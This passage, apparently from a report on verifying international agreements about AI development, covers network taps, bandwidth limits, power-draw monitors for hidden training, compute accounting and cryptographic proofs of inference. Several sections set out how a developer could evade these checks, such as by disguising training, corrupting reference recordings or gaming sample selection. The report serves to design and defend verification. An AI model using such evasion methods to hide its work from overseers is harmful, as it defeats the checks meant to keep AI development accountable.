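Another option is to analyse the data on the spot. In proposals called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a small "guarantee processor" next to the accelerator would check the accelerator's work against the agreed rule. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how the processor could then sign a certificate that the work complied, without any sensitive data leaving the machine. In principle this could work for all three example rules, if each can be written as a check that the processor can run.

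The network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, is a promising place for the processor. Data passing between servers goes through the card, which can also read the accelerator's memory directly. A data centre can replace the card with another manufacturer's, as Amazon does in some of its Nvidia systems. Server-management modules would be easier to replace, but they are not on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed them false readings.

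Unlike the gateway, a guarantee processor has to be trusted by both sides. It can be much simpler than an accelerator, so its designer could publish the full design for inspection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also suggests using three processors from different manufacturers and accepting the result that at least two of them produce. More ambitious checks need more computing power. The guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of an Nvidia Blackwell chip's computing power to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 processing units.

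An enclosure would have to protect the equipment from its owner, either by showing signs of tampering or by disabling the accelerator. In 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the American certification scheme for such protection. These devices secure cryptographic equipment, and engineers would have to adapt their enclosures to the shape and high heat output of AI accelerators.

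### Limits on the bandwidth between groups of chips

A verifier may need to learn less about the work if the network itself makes large-scale training impractical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose dividing accelerators into groups with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. A group could answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but many groups could not efficiently train a large model together.

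They illustrate the idea with Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, and groups of 128 H100s. In ordinary training, each group must send a correction for every weight about once every 6.2 seconds, which is roughly 810 gigabytes each time at two bytes per correction. During inference, a group receives and sends only tokens, which take up about 17 bits each.

| Traffic for one group of 128 accelerators | Kilobytes per second in one direction |
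|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131,000,000 |
| Training with 10,000 times less communication | 13,100 |
| Proposed limit | 125 |
| Text inference | 85 |

In the training method with less communication, groups train separately for many steps before exchanging results, and they compress what they send. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each change cuts communication by a factor of about 100, or about 10,000 together. They call this a rough guess, because the experiments on less frequent exchange used much smaller models and the compression result came from adjusting an already trained model. Even with both changes, the proposed limit of 125 kilobytes (one megabit) a second would make training about 100 times slower.

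The limit doesn't allow much faster inference. Cankaya and colleagues assume 2,000 tokens a second per accelerator, more than six times the rate behind the table. At 17 bits per token, a group would then need about 4.4 megabits a second. Raising the limit to that level would reduce the slowdown in training from about 100 times to about 24. Compressing the tokens or making the groups smaller could reduce the data rate each group needs. The 200 bytes of formatting around each token would exceed the limit many times over, so the developer would also have to add them outside the group.

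This method requires more changes to the network's layout than the gateway does. The example developer would have to divide its 30,000 reserved accelerators into about 235 groups and install switches that let inspectors see when they are in slow mode. Loading a model the size of Llama through the slow link would take about 75 days, so the switches would need to allow fast transfers perhaps every 48 hours. Inspections and cameras would guard against extra cables, and metal enclosures could block radio signals. A site might also have to stop generating images and video, which are much larger than text.

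Bandwidth limits only partly enforce the rule on inference-only chips. A single group of 128 accelerators could still train on its own. At the speed assumed for the example developer, it would perform about 1.3 × 10²³ operations in a month. That is little more than a thousandth of the 10²⁶ cap, but it could be enough to train a small model or modify an existing one. The limits would also allow inference-only chips to generate answers for reinforcement learning elsewhere, since the answers leave as ordinary tokens. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the method would be much less effective if generating such data came to account for most of the computation used in training.

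### Running a monitored network

Encryption inside the data centre complicates every kind of tap. If traffic is still encrypted when it reaches the gateway, the device can hash the encrypted data, but the developer must keep the keys so that a trusted cluster can decrypt the data later. A developer could hide information in its choice of keys, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two sides might generate the keys jointly as well.

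Internal taps may conflict with confidential computing, which can encrypt the data that accelerators send each other. Baker and colleagues suggest sharing the encryption keys only with chips that the developer supervises, or leaving the feature off in normal operation and testing it on a small part of the hardware. Leaving it off would weaken the developer's protection against theft and prevent the chip and tap layers from both running at full strength on the same accelerators.

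A gateway failure could cut off the developer's customers. The gateway has to keep a record of every open connection so that it can translate the headers it rewrote, and a backup without that record would break those connections when it took over. Cankaya and colleagues suggest dividing the work among many smaller devices, perhaps one for each block of several thousand accelerators. This should limit how many users a failure affects, but the verifier would have more equipment to guard. The fixed schedule for releasing packets would add 10 to 100 milliseconds of delay, which matters little to someone reading a reply that appears at about one token every 30 milliseconds.

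Large sites have several outside links, and some may carry traffic only when another fails. The verifier has to monitor these spare links too, since leaving even one unmonitored would defeat the system. Links to the developer's other sites also count as outside links. If the example developer trained a model across two of its data centres, the traffic between them would pass through the gateways and could far exceed the user traffic for which Cankaya and colleagues made their estimates.

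Maintenance gives people regular access to the equipment. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per 50,000 accelerator-hours. At that rate, the example developer's largest site would have 24 a day. Many would give technicians a legitimate reason to open a rack, where they could also disconnect a tap or add a cable. The developer would have similar worries about engineers sent by the verifier to repair the hash processor. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where staff of the inspected country accompany inspectors continuously. For the verifier, they suggest tamper-evident enclosures, with routine inspection of a random sample. The optical splitters would not reveal a new cable laid around the gateway, because they capture only the traffic on their own fibre.

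## Can power readings reveal undeclared training?

Secret training that sends almost no data out of the building could go undetected at the network gateway, but it would still use electricity. A verifier can measure the current in a supply cable with a sensor clamped around it, without reading the developer's data or trusting the software on its chips. Power readings suit the rule that reserves 30,000 accelerators for inference, since the verifier mainly needs to know whether any of them are being used for training.

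### How training and inference draw power

Training runs the model forward, as inference does, but then runs a backward pass to calculate corrections to the weights and applies them. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, as Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026).

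The weight update in training mostly moves data to and from memory, so the chip's power briefly dips. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this step helped most in recognising training (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026).

During inference, an accelerator does a burst of heavy arithmetic to process a user's prompt (prefill), then produces the reply one token at a time (decode), which depends more on memory speed and draws less power. It may sit idle between requests. A detector has to treat all three states as normal.

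### Classifiers trained on examples

Scher and Thiergart describe two ways to use such signals. The verifier can record labelled examples of training and permitted work on its own chips and use them to build a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings into categories. Or it can record only the permitted work, on the developer's chips, and later flag anything that differs. Kimpson calls the second method a signature check.

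Gargiulo and Kulp built a classifier to tell training, inference and non-AI work apart by the current a chip draws. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads, taking ten million readings a second. The classifier was 97 per cent accurate on models it had not been shown. Keeping only one reading in 256 made little difference to its accuracy, so a slower instrument might be enough.

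Rahman and Tajdari instead used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, their classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, and it mistook about 3 per cent of the other work for training. But the developer controls the software that reports these readings and could forge them. The researchers therefore say their result holds only if the chips protect the readings from tampering, and that requirement raises the same security problems as workload certificates. An external probe avoids those problems, but inspectors need physical access to install it and probably a continuous presence to guard it.

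Both teams also disguised training and tested their classifiers on disguises missing from the examples the classifiers had learned from. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four such disguises in 680 further recordings. Their classifier caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the fourth. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent, but they devised the rule with that disguise in mind, so the improvement is weak evidence of how the classifier would handle other unfamiliar disguises.

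Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them. In the last round, the attacker could study the existing classifier, and detection of unseen disguises fell to between 43 and 87 per cent. Once the researchers added those disguises to the training examples, the classifier caught all of them. This suggests that disguises defeat a classifier mostly when it has not been trained on them.

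Two findings favour the verifier. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a developer hiding training would have to divert more chip time. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training that they spread across several GPUs, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. However, they used servers with up to eight GPUs, whereas frontier training uses thousands.

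### Checking against recordings of permitted work

A signature check tests only whether the current looks like declared work, so it does not need to anticipate disguises. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this kind of check on a single H200 and found no earlier study that had tried one with external sensors. The recordings total 23.4 hours, at about 200,000 readings a second. The AI model had 168 million weights, about 1/2,400 as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

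The software cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each one with 25 measurements of the current's shape. Kimpson fitted an anomaly detector only to windows of prefill, decode and idle time. The detector gives a high score to any window that is easy to separate from the rest. The alarm threshold is the score exceeded by 5 per cent of windows in separate recordings of declared work. Because a single odd window means little, an alarm starts only when three of five consecutive windows are above the threshold.

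The check flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows, including training under five kinds of disguise. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 scored episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, inside declared inference. The check caught all of them, after a median delay of 3.0 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is the weakest of these results. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, and the one alarm came while it was idle. The test day included less than half an hour of declared decode and no declared prefill. Kimpson calculates that the absence of alarms during decode is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.3 false alarms an hour.

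The detection rates do not show that signature checks beat classifiers. Kimpson did not test the disguise that most reduced detection in the two earlier studies, and did not adapt any disguise to the detector. A classifier that Kimpson fitted on the same GPU also caught all 188 episodes, though it raised three false alarms during the half-hour of decode.

The stronger argument for the signature check is that classifiers may not transfer well to unfamiliar permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp published a version of their classifier trained on disguises. When Kimpson applied it to the new recordings, it labelled every window of declared prefill as training.

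An alarm from the signature check means the chip did something undeclared, which need not be training. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a run that performed the steps of training but discarded every update to the weights. Inspectors would have to find out what happened in each case.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The accuracy of a signature check depends on its reference, the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson tested what happens if inspectors leave some of that work out. With only decode in the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip sat idle. This made the monitor useless, but the mistake was obvious, and inspectors could correct it by recording the missing work.

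A corrupted reference is more dangerous, because the detector may treat training as normal if the developer manages to train while inspectors are recording. Even a little training in the recordings that set the threshold can do harm. The threshold is the score that 5 per cent of the recorded windows exceed, so if training makes up 5 per cent of them, the threshold rises to the level of the training scores. When Kimpson added 18 training windows to 340 legitimate ones, detection of one disguised run fell to zero, but the monitor did not raise alarms during declared work, so it looked the same as a sound one.

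An honest omission can also make a monitor fail without any visible sign. In one test, Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings used to fit the detector but kept it in those used to set the threshold. The detector gave the unfamiliar idle time high scores, which raised the threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

The verifier can test for this by running known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. With the misplaced idle time, the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training, while the sound one flagged all of it. But with the 18 added windows, the monitor still flagged over 99 per cent of ordinary training while missing the disguised run. Test runs therefore have to resemble the disguises a cheat might use.

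Inspectors also need to know that nobody is training while they record the reference power signatures. Kimpson likens this to nuclear warhead verification, where inspectors may compare a warhead with a template but must first establish that the template is genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest recording permitted work on the verifier's own hardware. The developer would then have no part in the recording, but the signatures would have to remain valid on the developer's chips.

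The reference would need regular maintenance. When Kimpson built trial references, each from a single session, they flagged an average of 29 per cent of decode windows from other days, so inspectors should record over several days. A developer that serves many models would have more kinds of work to record, and nobody has measured how quickly the recording task grows with the number of models.

### False alarms across 100,000 accelerators

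At one false alarm per 8.8 chip-hours, the example developer's 100,000 accelerators would produce about 11,400 false alarms an hour, including about 3,400 from the 30,000 accelerators reserved for inference.

This calculation assumes that every accelerator has its own sensor and alarm, behaves like Kimpson's H200, and is idle about 95 per cent of the time, as that chip was. A commercial fleet should be much busier. The estimate also relies on a single false alarm in 8.8 hours. If false alarms occur at random, that is compatible with anything from about 300 to 63,000 an hour across the fleet. For a fleet that spent all its time on decode, the upper limit of 6.3 an hour per chip would allow 630,000 an hour. In practice, alarms might also come in bunches, for example after a software update, which could make them easier to explain.

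To limit false alarms to one a day across the fleet, the false-alarm rate per chip would have to be about 270,000 times lower. Demonstrating such a rate would take far more data, on the order of 1,000 accelerators monitored for 100 days.

However, the verifier can take longer than three seconds to decide, because the developer would need weeks to reach the training cap even with its whole fleet. This leaves time to gather evidence before raising an alarm. The verifier can also monitor many chips with one meter.

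### One meter for many accelerators

When accelerators train a model together, they all compute, then mostly wait while they exchange results, then compute again, so their combined power draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated how a meter on the supply to a rack or a whole building could detect this pattern.

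Pooling strengthens the signal because the chips' power use rises and falls together. If 100 accelerators train together, the swing in their combined power is 100 times that of one chip. Independent random fluctuations partly cancel, so they grow only with the square root of the number of chips and are ten times as large. The training signal is therefore ten times clearer than it would be on one chip. But if only one of the 100 is training, its signal is ten times harder to see than with a meter of its own. Pooling is much better suited to finding large training runs than to checking every chip in the reserved pool.

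A simple meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. Every training step waits for the slowest chip, so the speed of the cycle drifts. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a slowly changing frequency. In the simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 per cent of windows without training.

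At that rate, each meter would still produce about three false alarms a day. The researchers reduce this number by combining windows. For each window, they calculate *p*, the share of innocent windows that would look at least as suspicious, and convert it into a factor of 1/(2√*p*). An unremarkable window with *p* = 0.5 gives 0.71, and a suspicious one with *p* = 0.01 gives 5. They multiply the factors as the day goes on and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five such suspicious windows in a row would trigger an alarm, but the effect of a single one soon fades as ordinary windows shrink the product. If the innocent windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 1 in 1,000 however long the verifier watches.

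Three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run produced an alarm. If each meter covered 100 accelerators, the example developer would need 1,000 meters, and at that rate inspectors could expect one or two false alarms a day. The most effective disguise the researchers found escaped detection for a whole day in 13 per cent of runs. In a trial with a small model, it required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

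Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real multi-GPU site and designed their own model of inference power. Servers that only read prompts, or that evaluate a model on a large batch of questions, can produce a power rhythm similar to training's and trigger a false alarm. Some sites also install energy storage to smooth their demand on the grid, which could flatten the signal. The verifier would then have to place its meter between the storage and the accelerators.

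### Does the declared work add up?

A training cap permits training below a certain size, so detecting training is of limited use. The verifier needs to know how much computation took place. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up the work that the developer has declared and inspectors have verified, then compares the total with what the chips could have done. If the remaining capacity is too small for a violation, the developer has shown that none occurred at that site.

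At the assumed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per accelerator, the example developer's largest site, with 50,000 accelerators, could perform 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. If 4 × 10²⁵ of those operations were verified, the remaining 1.2 × 10²⁵ would be unexplained, which is more than enough to push a model already at nine-tenths of the cap over it.

A gap between declared and estimated computation does not prove cheating. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but the hardware performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Counting the repeats would require the developer's own usage records. Chips may also have been idle, which is fairly easy to check with a power meter. An Nvidia A100 drew 63 to 96 watts when idle in one set of tests and about 370 watts under full load in another.

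It is much harder to infer from a busy chip's power draw how many operations it performed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on A100s and found that it varied about 25-fold. The main reason was the number format, since calculations with more digits use more energy. Even within a single 16-bit format, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mostly because the values being multiplied differed.

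This uncertainty could conceal undeclared work. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If declared work uses 42 per cent of that capacity at the lowest energy per operation, about 143 watts are unaccounted for, because the verifier must allow for the highest. Uncertainty about the power the chip uses for everything besides arithmetic adds another 41 watts. The least energy a hidden operation can use is 0.51 picojoules, so 184 watts could power about 361 trillion of them a second, or 1.16 times the chip's maximum 16-bit rate. The chip can exceed that rate because the hidden operations use a simpler 8-bit format, which it processes twice as fast.

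Further evidence or assumptions reduce the amount of hidden work that the reading cannot exclude:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot exclude, as a share of the chip's declared-format capacity |
|---|---|
| Power use and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| Also the energy the declared work needs, from rerunning it at the same chip settings | 0.34 |
| Also that hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI calculations measured | 0.071 |
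| Also that the chip was in use throughout and never cold | 0.059 |

These are upper limits, and a cheat might not be able to exploit every uncertainty at once. In a demonstration, though, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy use of an honest run while performing extra work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The limit falls from near 1 to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the chip's clock speed, and no outside method for reading it is ready for use. The last two rows depend on assumptions about what a cheat would do.

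Nobody has extended the calculation from one chip to a data centre, where a developer could choose how to spread its declared work. If the best figure of 0.059 carried over, it would equal 5.9 per cent of the fleet's capacity. But a developer already at nine-tenths of the cap needs only 0.8 per cent of a year's fleet time to reach it.

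## How can a verifier check that the declared computation is what ran?

A power meter may show that an accelerator was busy, but the developer can still describe the work falsely. The verifier can test the description by recomputation, which means having another machine repeat some of the declared work and checking whether the results match. Alternatively, the developer could supply a mathematical proof of each result, which the verifier can check without repeating the work or seeing the model's weights. Anthropic published a prototype of such a proof system in November 2026, but its overhead is far too high for it to be used on everything.

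### Commit, choose, repeat, compare

To let a verifier check that it serves only tested models, the example developer records four things for each reply: the user's request, the hash of the weights, the random numbers used to choose words, and the reply. It then commits to the record, and the network gateway's hashes could serve as the commitment. The verifier chooses records at random only after the developer has committed to them. A machine in a trusted cluster runs the model again on the chosen requests, and inspectors compare the new replies with the recorded ones.

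A developer that knew the sample in advance would run only those jobs honestly, so it must have no influence over the choice. Some designs compute the sample from the commitment, which saves an exchange of messages. A cheating developer can then alter a harmless detail, see which sample results, and repeat until the sample contains only jobs it ran honestly. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), Lim and Yong propose proving random parts of a model's computation. Their method has this weakness when no outside source supplies the random number. Song reports in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) that exploiting it takes 12.5 milliseconds. Choosing the sample with the random numbers that both sides generate jointly for the gateway would solve the problem.

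If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *k* records, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, because each check misses with probability 1 − *p* and the cheating goes undetected only if all *k* checks miss. For example, if the developer has misreported 0.1 per cent of its records and the verifier checks 3,200, the chance that every check misses is 0.999^3200, or about 4 per cent, so the verifier finds a false record about 96 per cent of the time.

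The formula does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a trillion replies as for a million. At the 200 million tokens a second that Cankaya and colleagues assume for 100,000 accelerators, 3,200 replies of 1,000 tokens each amount to 16 milliseconds of traffic. However, rare violations are much harder to detect. If the developer used an untested model for one reply in 100,000, the same 3,200 checks would find it only about 3 per cent of the time.

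The records also vary in size, so a developer could put its false claims into a few very large jobs. Song's design deals with this by making jobs that need more computation more likely to be sampled. The 96 per cent figure also holds only if inspectors recognise every false record they draw. If they missed half of them, it would fall to about 80 per cent.

### Why an honest rerun can differ

Accelerators mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

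Many of the numbers an accelerator computes are sums of thousands of products, and it divides those sums among its processing units. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that the results change with the program that does the arithmetic, the grouping of requests and the order of addition. An honest developer's reply may therefore depend slightly on how many other users were waiting at the time.

These differences are usually harmless. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software picks one using a random number, so rounding affects the choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. But each token depends on the ones before it, so one changed token can make the rest of the reply completely different. The verifier can avoid this by giving the second machine the recorded reply instead of having it generate a new one. At each position, the machine computes which token the model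 would have produced after the recorded text so far. A near tie then causes one mismatch, and the rest of the reply can still be compared. The check is also faster than generating the reply, because the machine can process all the positions at once, as it does with a prompt.

The verifier still has to decide which mismatches to tolerate. DiFR, a method that Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues published in 2025, offers two ways to do this. In the first, both machines use the same random numbers, so a token from the approved model should match the verifier's choice unless the two scored almost equally. A token that scores far below the verifier's choice is suspicious even if it reads well. The second compares compressed copies of the model's intermediate results. For either method, the verifier can run the approved model on several kinds of machine, measure how much the results differ, and set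 the tolerance just above that.

Song reports that DiFR detects a model reduced to four bits per weight, a common way to save money, with a score above 0.999. The score is the chance that the method rates a dishonest sample as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would give 0.5. This is strong evidence that DiFR can catch a crude substitution. It might be harder to catch a model that the developer had secretly given a little extra training on one dangerous subject, since its replies on everything else could stay within the tolerance.

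A tight tolerance can flag honest records as violations. If one honest record in 1,000 fell outside it, 3,200 checks would produce about three false alarms. The same number of checks would find about three true violations if the developer had misreported 0.1 per cent of its records. Inspectors would then have to rerun the suspicious records on other machines, or look at the rate of mismatches instead of treating each one as a violation.

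Software that always adds numbers in the same order would remove most of the difficulty of checking a declared computation, and much of the room for hiding information in a model's replies. Estimates of its performance overhead vary widely. According to Song, the reproducible software in Verde, a system for settling disputes between companies that ran the same job, slows inference on a single GPU by 58 to 98 per cent. Two AI companies have reportedly found much lower overhead in training. DeepSeek calls it minimal, and Thinking Machines puts it at 5 per cent.

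### Repeating part of a training run

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the weights from which they can resume after a failure. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed using them to verify training. The developer commits to its checkpoints, data and code. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the recorded checkpoint. Each segment has to start from the weights the previous one produced, so omitting a secret stretch of training would leave a visible gap.

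*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) classes checkpoint replay as a method that takes little compute and gives statistical assurance. The compute needed depends on the length of the segments between checkpoints. Suppose the example developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations at its largest site, which takes about 58 days, and saves 1,000 checkpoints. Each segment then contains 10²³ operations. A trusted cluster with 1,000 accelerators would need almost three days to repeat one segment, so it could check about ten a month. Ten checks would have about a 65 per cent chance of catching a developer that had falsified a tenth of the segments, and about a 10 per cent chance if it had falsified 1 per cent.

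Smaller samples would help more than a bigger cluster. Since each group of accelerators processes its own share of the examples in a training step, the verifier could repeat just one group's share. With groups of 128 chips and a step every 6.2 seconds, as in Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, repeating one share would take about 13 minutes on one accelerator. The same trusted cluster could repeat 3,200 shares in about 42 minutes. But the verifier would need the exact weights from each sampled step, and developers do not save a checkpoint at every step. The verifier could instead name a sample as soon as the developer had committed to the result, but the developer would then have only seconds to copy the weights before the next update.

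Rounding errors also build up during training, because each step of the rerun starts from weights that already differ slightly from the originals. A longer segment therefore needs a wider tolerance, which makes cheating harder to detect.

### Reinforcement learning with outside tools

During reinforcement learning, a model often uses tools to produce its answers. It may run a program, search the web or query a database, then continue from the result. The same search may return different pages a few months later, so to make the run repeatable, the developer has to record every tool response along with the model's tokens and their grades. The developer also has to record which version of the weights produced each answer, since the weights may change while the model is working on a long task.

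With these records, the verifier can give the saved tool responses back to the model and check its tokens as it would for replies to users. This does not establish that the responses were genuine, and Song explicitly excludes the truth of tool outputs from *FlashProve-Next*'s guarantees. A developer could replace search results with lessons written by an undeclared model, and every recomputation would still match. The verifier could compare the records with the gateway's hashes of incoming traffic to confirm what arrived from outside, but it would still have to find out who sent it. For tools that run inside the data centre, such as a program that tests code, inspectors could also rerun the tool.

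### How a proof can replace the rerun

Cryptographers have long known how to prove that a computation was correct without showing all of it. The developer translates the model's arithmetic into a very large set of equations between whole numbers and commits to the weights and intermediate results. It can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show the verifier that the committed values satisfy all the equations, without disclosing the values.

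Most of a model's arithmetic consists of long sums of products. Xia and colleagues explain how a procedure called sumcheck can test such a sum without anyone repeating it. In each round, the developer describes the sum with a simple polynomial and the verifier replies with a random number, which halves the number of remaining terms. Thirty rounds reduce a billion terms to one value, which the verifier can compare with the commitment. To defend a false total, the developer would have to send a wrong polynomial. It would agree with the correct one at only a few points, so the verifier's random number would almost certainly expose it. For functions that are awkward to express through addition and multiplication, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

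The verifier does very little in this procedure, and the developer does a great deal.

### What FlashProve achieved

Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and released it on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its weights (about 17 billion) for each token.

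The developer first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can then prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds with 24 threads or 21 seconds with one. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of 14.3 hours for an earlier system, VerInf, to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

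The overhead is still large. Anthropic's team found that proving with FlashProve took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, across its runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, the comparison was with prompt processing, the fast part of inference. The published figures imply that vLLM read about 7,900 tokens a second on each GPU. Writing replies is slower. If a GPU wrote 2,000 tokens a second, as Cankaya and colleagues assume, proving them at 110 a second would take about 18 times as long. This is only a rough estimate because the assumed writing speed does not come from tests of Llama 4 Maverick.

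The speed of 110 tokens a second also depends on proving requests in batches of 24. A customer who needs a single proof would wait longer. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method that shares the Meta model's name, cites 58.8 seconds for one on an H100.

Solberg notes that, by default, each FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply but applies a looser test. Ticong reports that the researchers measured no loss of speed from using it. FlashProve also cannot detect when someone has cut a reply short, because the remaining part passes as a complete reply. Infobae lists further limits that Anthropic acknowledges: the system handles at most 1,024 tokens of context, works only with mixture-of-experts models, and hides the weights but not the model's architecture.

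### The mismatch with ordinary inference

FlashProve's equations require whole numbers, so it proves a converted version of the model that does no floating-point arithmetic. Solberg reports that the converted model's top choice differed from the 16-bit original's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If such differences occurred independently, then even at the lower rate more than 999 in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would contain at least one.

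Anthropic's researchers also scored 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference. None matched the converted model's top choice at every position, according to Ticong. An honest developer therefore cannot serve its usual model and attach strict FlashProve proofs afterwards. It must either serve the converted model or persuade the verifier to accept the looser test, which a reply produced in some other way may also pass.

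Serving a converted model may not hurt customers much. Solberg's own system, Sable, also uses whole numbers, and its versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. Sable covers every token of a reply, including random choices, and handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens. However, its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would be enough to reveal the weights.

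Song takes the opposite approach and leaves the developer's floating-point software unchanged. The system records intermediate results during inference, and a background program later proves that randomly chosen operations stayed within their expected rounding error. Each check starts from the operation's recorded inputs, so errors do not build up. In tests on five models, the rounding limits wrongly rejected none of 1.85 million blocks of matrix arithmetic. Recording slowed a small model by 1 to 13 per cent.

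The guarantee is loose, though, because the default settings let a provider skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Tightening that limit to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the work of proving by about 6.6. *FlashProve-Next* is also a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

### Proving only a sample

A verifier does not need a proof of everything. If the work resembles FlashProve's benchmark, the extra computation is simply the share proved multiplied by the overhead:

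| Share of the work proved | Extra computation at 72 times | Extra computation at 94 times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 7.2 per cent | 9.4 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 72 per cent | 94 per cent |
| All of it | 7,200 per cent | 9,400 per cent |

A developer would notice even the smallest of these. For the 100,000 accelerators of the example developer, 7.2 per cent means another 7,200.

The sampling formula works for proofs as well as for reruns, and the number of samples it requires does not depend on the volume of traffic. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove 3,200 requests of 1,024 tokens in a little over eight hours. The proofs would fill about 60 gigabytes, and one 24-thread processor could check them in about 15 hours. So if FlashProve can handle the requests at all, the overhead does not prevent a verifier from detecting a developer that misreports one request in 1,000. The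 overhead becomes prohibitive when every customer wants a proof, or when the verifier is looking for very rare violations.

Lighter methods prove only randomly chosen parts of a single computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the prover commits to a record of all the steps, then discloses only a few randomly chosen chains of them. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion weights.

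Proving only a sample of the computation reduces the work but gives less certainty. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong divided the computation of a model with 70 billion weights into 163 blocks and proved five of them, which took 1,259 seconds according to Song. They chose two of the five blocks in advance and the other three at random from the remaining 161. If a cheat had falsified only one of those 161 blocks, the random sample would have included it about 2 per cent of the time. Sampling like this is suited to detecting violations that affect most of the computation, such as running a smaller model.

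### Proofs of training

Training is much harder to prove than inference because the proof must also cover the backward pass and the updates to the weights. Xia and colleagues cite VeriLoRA, a system for low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, proving one step took two to four minutes on a single GPU, roughly 1,000 times as long as the step. At that ratio, proving one step in 1,000 would double the GPU time needed for training. Proving every step of a run that reached the cap of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the example developer's whole fleet for nearly 80 years.

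*zkLLMPoT* (2026) offers a proof that requires much less computation, which certifies a finished checkpoint's performance on inputs that an auditor chooses. Proving time does not depend on how long the developer trained the model. Proving took 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking took less than half a second. Such a proof might support a rule about what a model can do, but it would not help enforce a cap on training, because a developer could reach the same performance with far more computation than it declared.

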